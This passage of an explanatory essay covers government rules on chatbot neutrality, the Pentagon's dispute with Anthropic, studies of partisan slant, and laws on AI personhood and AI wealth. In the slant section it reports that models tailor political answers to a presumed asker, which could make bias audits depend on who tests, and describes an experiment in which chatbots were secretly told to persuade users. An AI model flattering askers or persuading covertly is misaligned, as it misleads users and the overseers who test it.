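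Some commenters wanted the FTC to do more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, asks in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) for chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. FDD's research found that American models cite state-aligned media too much when they answer questions about international conflicts. State outlets publish a great deal and don't need paywalls, so AI systems find their articles easily. A chatbot can therefore lean towards a government's views without anyone at the company intending it. The FTC's theory, which concentrates on deliberate steering, would probably not cover this.

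### From "unbiased AI principles" to "reasonable efforts"

While the FTC was considering the private market, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, was rewriting the contracts agencies use to buy AI. GSA published the first draft in March, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both of Trump's principles, and it named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma.

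That draft would also have given the government the right to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not have refused a request because of the company's own "discretionary policies". GSA added that companies would not have to retrain their models, so a model might still have refused some requests because of its training.

GSA's second draft, published in June, removed the contested reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but the law firm Venable (2026) notes that GSA still wanted a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". Contractors could not embed ideological judgements through their choice of training data, their system prompts or several other methods. The draft also made their duty stricter, because they now had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

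Officials could also have tested models without warning. They could have kept the tests secret unless they used the results to take action against a contractor for bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

The industry objected mainly to being held responsible for things it could not control. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose platform can run other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir thought it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model did. A group representing contractors added that such firms could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

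GSA issued the clause at the end of September. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that responds to factual questions, prioritises accuracy and admits uncertainty. If the government ends a contract because of a company's failings, the company pays no more than 25% of the order's value towards removing the model.

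| Version | What the model should be | What the contractor must do | When the government may suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | Truthful and neutral, with DEI named as a dogma | Make "commercial efforts" | Until the contractor fixes the problem |
| June draft | Truthful and neutral, without naming DEI | "Ensure" it | Until the contractor fixes the problem |
| Issued in September | Factual, accurate and objective | Make "reasonable efforts" | At any time |

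The final wording has some of the advantages of thin agreement. People on the left and the right can both promise to try to be accurate, and a contractor no longer has to accept the government's view of what counts as ideological dogma. If a Democratic president takes office in 2029, officials might keep the clause unchanged.

But they could also use it very differently, because the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. The Sentencing Commission's members agreed on actual sentences even though they could not agree on a theory of punishment. The GSA clause does nearly the opposite, because everyone can accept the word "accuracy", but a company cannot tell from it whether an answer that mentions systemic racism would pass. Officials will decide that when they write the tests.

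GSA also seems to have softened the clause because companies complained about their legal risks, not because the political camps had moved closer. So the new wording looks more like vague language than a new agreement. It would look more like an agreement if the government published its tests and a later administration from the other party kept them.

The government also still uses the older wording. On 20 October, one day after the GSA clause was due to take effect, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent guidance to the armed forces. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. He supplied templates for requesting documents from vendors and for writing the "Unbiased AI Principles" into contracts, though officials may adapt the language to the risks of each purchase.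 A company selling the same model to two agencies might therefore have to promise one reasonable efforts at accuracy and the other, the Pentagon, ideological neutrality.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most damaging dispute was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which began as partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's models were also running on classified government networks. Both sides wanted the military to use Claude, and most uses didn't require them to settle who would decide the hardest cases.

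The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Anthropic's AI, but Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that months of negotiations failed, and that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then publicly attacked the company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, which excluded it from military contracts. Trump also banned the company across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

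The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that GSA released its first draft clause soon after this break. The draft would have required companies that sold AI to civilian agencies to allow its use for "any lawful Government purpose", so they would have faced much the same question.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. A commander who relies on an AI system needs to know that it will not stop working during a mission. A democratic argument also supports his position, because voters can remove a president and courts can stop an illegal programme, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could forbid uses it disliked, the companies with the best technology would have a lot of power over defence policy.

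Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its supporters can add that a company is normally free to turn down work it thinks is wrong. What counts as lawful can also change, so a company that accepts "any lawful use" today also accepts whatever a later Congress, or a new reading of existing law by government lawyers, might permit.

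If AI systems became reliable enough to control weapons safely, Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply, and the two sides might agree. If Anthropic still refused, the disagreement would have been partly about values. But better AI might make its objection to mass surveillance more important, because a more capable system could read more messages and draw more conclusions about the people who wrote them.

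Two courts have disagreed about the government's actions. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

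On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

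The September ruling left Anthropic shut out of military contracts, although Lin had blocked the wider bans. The company disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review it.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to the more serious kind of erosion, in which someone gives up a useful arrangement because of who will have control later. Claude was still as good at analysing documents and writing software as it had been. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude was worth 10 units a year more to the Pentagon than the next best model, and that a refusal at a critical moment would do 1,000 units of harm. The Pentagon would do better without Claude if it put the chance of a refusal above 1% a year. Anthropic might put the chance at one in 10,000 and see the decision to drop Claude as punishment. If a rival offered a nearly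 equal model, Claude's advantage might shrink to 1 unit, and any chance above one in 1,000 would be enough to end the arrangement.

A worry about unreliable software explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but it explains much less well why contractors were told to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. If Lin is right about the government's motives, a large part of this case was retaliation for the company's views. The dispute was also about military and police power in the next few years, so it is only indirect evidence about the far future.

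The case does offer some evidence of how firmly a company can hold to a position. Unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research in its early years, Anthropic's restrictions have been expensive to keep. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars and damaged its reputation shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. It may not have expected such a harsh response, and some customers may have admired its refusal. Even so, it kept its restrictions when giving them up would probably have been much cheaper.

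### China's official values

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. Companies also have to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex and age, and make their models' answers more accurate. Both issues also come up in the American argument over Colorado's law.

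A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these rules into tests. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking their models' answers, plus at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. A model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added general commitments to develop AI ethics rules and strengthen supervision.

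A Chinese company therefore has a clearer idea of what officials want than an American contractor that has promised to make reasonable efforts at accuracy. But Chinese companies are far less able to dispute the values they have to build in. American contractors can object in public, and GSA changed its clause twice after companies complained. Anthropic could also take the Pentagon to court and win at least part of its case.

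That makes it hard to know how much agreement there is behind their chatbots' answers. Some developers surely believe in the official values, and others probably follow them to stay in business. We can't tell which is which from their behaviour, just as we can't with the Mormon leaders who gave up plural marriage under threat of prison. If Beijing dropped its rules, some companies might retrain their models within weeks, while others might leave them as they are.

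## Do the public's views on chatbot values divide as sharply as the politics?

American voters are much less divided over chatbots' values than the fights in Washington suggest. Republicans and Democrats mostly see the same political slant in chatbots' answers, and both tend to prefer answers without it. They differ more over the companies that make chatbots, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with values.

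### What each party sees in the answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest study of this, by political scientists Andrew Hall, Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood of Stanford and Dartmouth. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights, to 24 language models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers and judge their slant. The raters did not know which model had written which answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so their feelings about the companies can't explain the results.

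On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second strongest. The company's owner, Elon Musk, promotes its chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI.

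A model from the Chinese company Alibaba was asked about the death penalty and argued for abolishing it because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. The researchers also told models to be neutral, and a Google model then gave strong arguments for both sides. Raters found answers like this less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them.

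In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of tests from late summer 2025. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters had scored as unslanted, though each party rated answers slanted its own way more highly than the other party did. The high ratings for unslanted answers could partly be because people call an answer slanted when they think it is bad. The experiment with neutral instructions is better evidence because there the researchers changed the answers themselves.

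Democrats and Republicans may both want neutral chatbots but disagree about what is neutral, so some of their agreement may be only about the word. In the later round, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models, and Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did. If a company adjusted its model until Republicans saw no slant, Democrats might then think it leaned right.

Neutrality can also go wrong. In 2024, Google's Gemini gave no clear answer when asked whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society. Hall also warns that neutral answers can favour the status quo. If Ruth and Ivan asked a carefully neutral chatbot whether digital minds should have rights, it might present rights as a departure from the norm that needs defending, which Ivan would probably like more than Ruth would.

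### Does it depend on how you ask?

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a 2026 test in which the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and counted how often they gave arguments from only one side. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", did so in 50%. The figure was 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in all its other answers.

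These numbers depend heavily on the Post's instructions, which limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The critique *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two of the models, removing the restrictions one at a time. It also dropped questions that don't divide the parties the way the Post assumed. One asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and the Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would say no.

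| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A chatbot can mention both sides but favour one. The critic also used a stricter measure that included how answers weighed the arguments and what they concluded. On that measure, he still rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, but only about 11% as solidly left. He rated 81% of Claude's answers as even-handed. AI models did most of the scoring, and he checked a sample by hand. Hall's team found that such scores often differ from ordinary Americans' judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

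Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested whether chatbots had moved right along with Washington by giving seven of them two political quizzes and comparing the answers with those from a 2024 study. Only Grok had clearly moved right, and only on one quiz; the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, even though half its answers in the Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments. It was also inconsistent, giving differing answers to 42.5% of the questions when asked each one three times.

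A chatbot's apparent politics also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Republicans and Democrats differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

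Törnberg and Schimmel think the models respond as if a person asking survey questions were an academic who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models what an unidentified user wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the option Democrats prefer. Users will see the left-leaning slant, but part of it may come from tailoring answers to please the presumed asker. This would make the government's planned tests for ideological content hard to interpret, because a model that would fail when tested by an academic might pass when tested by an official who mentioned being a conservative.

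A slant in one country can also be the middle ground in another. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six language models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Five were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok differed from the rest on migration, crime and gender. The critic of the Post's test points out that even conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded healthcare, so a chatbot that supports it sounds left-wing mainly to Americans.

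The Post's figures describe an earlier generation of models. AI companies replace their models every few months, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already released stronger ones by the time the critic scored his answers. Newer models aren't necessarily more neutral. One commenter on the critic's article reports that GPT-5.6 scores further left than any other model on the Political Compass quiz, while the much older GPT-4o is among the most moderate.

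### Asking the public about the rules

Companies could ask people directly how chatbots should behave. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to act, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger attempt to compare the Model Spec with public opinion.

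OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. The company chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

On average, participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, put off others and rejected the rest.

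The 80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, so participants could still disagree a lot with each other. Suppose each ranking comes down to choices between two answers. Ruth might depart from the rules on one fifth of the choices and Ivan on a different fifth. Each would agree with the rules 80% of the time, but they would disagree with each other 40% of the time. OpenAI says it left the differences between participants for future work. It also notes that people judged each example separately, without having to weigh one principle against another. People may find it easier to agree that a chatbot should be honest than to agree on what it should give up for honesty.

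### Do people dislike the values or the company?

Opinions of AI companies have become more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reports. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok widened too.

Republicans think more highly of OpenAI than Democrats do, even though they saw a stronger left-leaning slant in its chatbots' answers. This suggests that people don't judge the company mainly by its chatbots' politics. Anthropic's scores from the two parties were only 1 point apart, although it had publicly defied the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

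Reputation probably depends more on jobs and political alliances. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. President Trump's support for the industry may also have reassured Republicans and put off Democrats. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI for these reasons might still be content with how its chatbot answers questions about the death penalty.

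Republicans and Democrats also differ little over using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with doing so. In a survey of that size, the difference could easily be chance.

### How much do a chatbot's values matter?

These fights matter because people who talk to a chatbot about politics can change their minds a good deal, though about 56% of Verasight's respondents never use chatbots to learn about politics.

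*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, then rated it again. The study measured persuasion against a control group who chatted about something unrelated. Ordinary members of the public moved participants 4.7 points towards their side, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and AI moved them about 13.

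The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

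Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven AI models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Claude models were the most persuasive.

In all these experiments the AI openly argued a case, but a company that wanted to spread its values might prefer to do it quietly, through ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this quiet approach on 3,160 people who used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four normal weeks, the researchers secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For eight weeks these chatbots raised the subject whenever they could do so without arousing suspicion, such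 as in conversations about the economy. At the end, some of the people whose chatbots had behaved normally had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

One open conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). The researchers chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it, so covert argument would probably have even less effect on a subject like abortion.

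These results fit with those of Hackenburg and colleagues. In the British experiments, people spent a median of 14 minutes discussing a single policy with an AI that could use its best arguments. But a covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and then limit its arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would need to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that governments could regulate open persuasion more easily and users would be more likely to resent it.

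Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments haven't appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. But even a small shift could matter in a close referendum. Someone might also use the same assistant for years, much longer than eight weeks, and nobody yet knows whether covert effects would add up or fade.

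A chatbot's values could also matter without changing anyone's mind. Hall points out that AI systems increasingly act for their users as well as advising them. Suppose Ivan lets an AI system manage his donations, and it gives a little more to research on digital minds than he would have chosen. He might never change his opinion, but his money would support Ruth's side. Experiments on persuasion can't detect this kind of influence.

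### Early signs of a distant disagreement, or ordinary party politics?

The fights over chatbots can be read as a sign that distant value disagreements are already becoming actionable. Whoever decides how a chatbot answers questions about the long run can change many conversations at once. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that he released a new version the next day, which named low birth rates instead. People who disagree about how many humans there should be in future might reasonably care that one man could change the chatbot's answer overnight.

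But most of the evidence fits ordinary party politics in a new medium at least as well. The questions in these tests are mainly about taxes, healthcare, the death penalty and other subjects that divided the parties long before chatbots existed. People have also fought over the slant of earlier media. Hall notes that in 1870 almost 90% of urban American dailies that covered politics advertised their link to a party. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and critics complained that the rule led many broadcasters to avoid such issues.

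The fights are therefore weak evidence that disagreements about the far future have become actionable. They more strongly suggest that politicians and companies will fight over who sets an AI system's values once many people use it, even when most voters would settle for a neutral system.

Under either reading, people's trust in the government to regulate AI would shift when the White House changed hands, so such a shift doesn't show which reading is right. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. That looks like party politics, but people who cared about the far future would also trust the government more while their own side ran it, because their side would then have more control over what comes next.

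A better test would compare people within the same party who want different far futures. Researchers could find Republicans who share Ruth's hopes for digital minds and others who share Ivan's hopes for a human future, and offer them all a free medical assistant better than any rival. They would tell everyone that the company's leaders want a future full of digital minds, and tell a random half that the company will probably have a large say in whether that happens.

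If the fights are only party politics, the two groups should accept the assistant about equally often, whatever the researchers tell them about the company's influence. If distant value disagreements have become actionable, more of the people who agree with Ivan should reject it, especially in the half who expect the company to shape the future. They would be giving up better medical advice because of who might gain control later. Researchers could repeat the test among Democrats to check whether the result depends on how one party feels about technology companies.

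## Which other long-run questions are already being decided?

Lawmakers, AI companies and religious leaders have begun to take positions on three questions that Ruth and Ivan until recently could have argued about only in theory: whether an AI system can be a person, who should own the wealth AI produces, and whether anyone should build AI far beyond human ability. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, touched on all three in a Vatican speech on 30 October. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that people should share the benefits of AI fairly, especially with those most in need. He also valued a reliable system above an exceptionally powerful one whose effects nobody could properly foresee or control.

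The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who heard the speech, fully endorsed its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). People of many religions and none could probably do the same, because the points are more general than laws can be and leave most of the hard choices open.

### Can an AI system be a person?

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, such as owning property or answering a lawsuit. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have some of the same rights because this is useful. An AI system could become a legal person in either way, and several American states have voted to prevent both.

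The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) made Idaho the first US state to deny personhood to AI, and it also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's April 2026 law covers only AI and other machines.

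| Bill | House vote | Senate vote | Covers nature as well as AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2024 | 58–11 | 19–6 | Yes | Became law |
| Tennessee, 2026 | 93–2 | 26–6 | No | Became law |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | 94–2 | No floor vote recorded | No | Stalled |

State votes on AI personhood might suggest that the parties are moving closer together. Utah's Senate split along party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. Two years later, only two members of Tennessee's House voted no, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, so nearly all the Democrats who voted must have voted yes. The same is true of Oklahoma's House, according to the roll call in PolicyRisk's *HB 3546* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Democrat is introducing a similar bill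 in Kentucky.

But Utah's Democrats may have been voting on legal rights for rivers rather than on AI. An environmental group urged the governor to veto that bill. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes how a similar bill began in Washington state. Voters in the city of Everett had given the Snohomish River legal rights, and a Republican legislator responded by proposing to ban legal status for a long list of things that happened to include AI. Tennessee's Senate also looks less united than its House, since the six votes against the bill equal the number of Democratic senators.

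Legislators have very different reasons for supporting laws that deny AI personhood. The sponsor of the Oklahoma bill, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer and worries about people trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The sponsor of an Ohio bill cites the belief that God made humans in his image. The Kentucky bill would stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. These legislators can all support the same kind of law without discussing what a mind is, which makes their agreement incompletely theorized in Sunstein's sense.

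Ruth could vote for Tennessee's law too. She might think today's software feels nothing, and she has as much reason as anyone to want companies to pay for the harm their products do. She would find Ohio's bill much harder to accept. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", and its definition of AI expressly includes artificial superintelligence. The bill would also void any marriage to an AI system and make owners or users responsible for harm the system causes. Ruth could accept the rule on responsibility without believing that no machine will ever feel anything. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page lists the bill as still in committee.

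Supporters of bans like Tennessee's give up almost nothing today, much as embryologists gave up almost nothing under the 14-day limit in 1984. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article and runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He objects that the bans have no expiry date and don't distinguish between today's systems and future ones. He suggests making legislators vote again after ten years, or forcing a review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed.

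A later legislature can repeal any of these laws, so Rost goes too far when he writes that every one closes the question permanently. But because the laws have no expiry date, people who want to change them have to win a vote. Rost also worries that researchers and regulators will treat the question as settled. He compares the laws to a 1996 ban on using federal disease-control money to promote gun control. The ban didn't forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. He grants that the AI laws don't restrict research money.

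*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. The researchers' median estimate was a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's median estimates were 30% and 60%. Both groups were divided over what rights or protections such systems should have.

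Another survey found the public much less united than the legislators. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, by Anthis and colleagues, reports that in 2023 one in five American adults thought some AI system was already sentient. It also found that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it. Some people must have supported both, perhaps because they thought it wrong to make a mind and then treat it as property.

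### What AI companies do about possible minds

Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain", and it has taken some inexpensive precautions. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued the same year that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

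Ivan probably wouldn't object to a chatbot that ends conversations with abusive users, but he would object if concern for its welfare stopped people from switching it off. We can therefore learn little from Anthropic's precautions about how much people would sacrifice for AI systems. The precautions also don't conflict with the state laws, which concern legal status.

Hoel and Aguirre want companies to settle the matter by building "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. They also argue that even a conscious system wouldn't have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, because personhood requires a single subject that lasts over time and advanced AI increasingly works in swarms.

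This compromise would work very well for anyone who mainly fears mistreating machines by accident, and Ivan would be delighted with it. But it would deliberately prevent the minds Ruth most wants to exist. If companies adopted it widely, their choice of network design would begin to settle her largest disagreement with Ivan, though neither of them had a say in it.

The juristic route could open sooner, because states can take it without settling whether AI is conscious. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. Such an agent could in practice hold property and sign contracts, which is why they see almost any grant of rights to AI as a step towards humans losing power. Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems from serving as company directors or officers, but a state that earns money from registering companies might decide differently.

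*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also passed laws declaring that embryos are people. Some supporters of those laws argue that embryos count because they could become people. The article raises the question of why the same logic wouldn't cover AI, which some expect to develop human characteristics. The Ohio sponsor's answer is that only humans bear God's image, which nobody could test by studying AI systems. This dispute is about ultimate values, so better evidence about consciousness would resolve it only for people who think consciousness is what matters.

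So agreement has probably grown on the narrow question of whether today's AI systems should be legal persons, but people have never agreed much on what they would owe a machine that could suffer.

### Who should own the wealth from AI?

By default, whoever owns an AI system owns what it produces. Ohio's bill would write this into law by assigning everything an AI system generates to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Governments can now choose whether to take a share for everyone else.

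Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The shares would go into a public fund that Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. One policy analyst called the idea "nutty", and other critics expect it to weaken American companies and drive them abroad.

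Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the fund. If AI shares lost half their value, the same payments would use up about 10% of the fund each year. If the shares became ten times as valuable, 5% of the fund would pay everyone about $10,000. People who disagree about how rich AI will make these companies therefore also disagree about how much the plan is worth.

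Other proposals would raise or share the money differently. In October 2025, Anthropic published policy ideas that included taxes on AI output and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving everyone a share of AI computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Such a share could affect the far future more directly than cash would. Ruth might use hers to run digital minds. Ivan might have no use for his and sell it to the highest bidders, who might be Ruth's friends.

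Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. The closest the United States has come to public ownership is the stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that the Trump administration took in August 2025, with Sanders's support. The stake was meant to strengthen American chipmaking and paid citizens nothing, but it shows that a Republican president and a socialist senator can both accept partial public ownership of a technology company.

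Much of this dispute is about percentages, on which people could compromise. Someone who wants a 50% tax and someone who wants none could agree on 20%, and evidence about whether companies would move abroad might bring them closer. Compromise is harder with someone who thinks taking shares from their owners is theft at any percentage.

Two other parts of the dispute are closer to Ruth and Ivan's disagreement. One is whose interests count. Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, while the Pope wants the whole world to share in the benefits. Divided among everyone on Earth, the same $340 billion would come to about $40 each. People who care equally about everyone might still prefer the global split, since $40 means far more to someone very poor than $1,000 does to most Americans.

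The second question is control. If the fund's shares carried votes, the government would hold half the votes in each large AI company and could influence what values the company trained into its models. Someone who was happy to share the money might oppose the fund for that reason. Non-voting shares would let the fund share the money without giving the government that influence.

It is too early to say whether agreement over how to share the wealth from AI has narrowed. Almost nobody says that a few people should keep all of it, but people have agreed on few details beyond that. Most Americans doubt that everyone will benefit, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*.

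### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Agreement is clearest on the speed of AI development. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

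Most of the public was worried about AI long before it could do a skilled person's day of work unaided. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, 72% of voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. The questions in later polls differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results show no sign of a large rise in concern since then.

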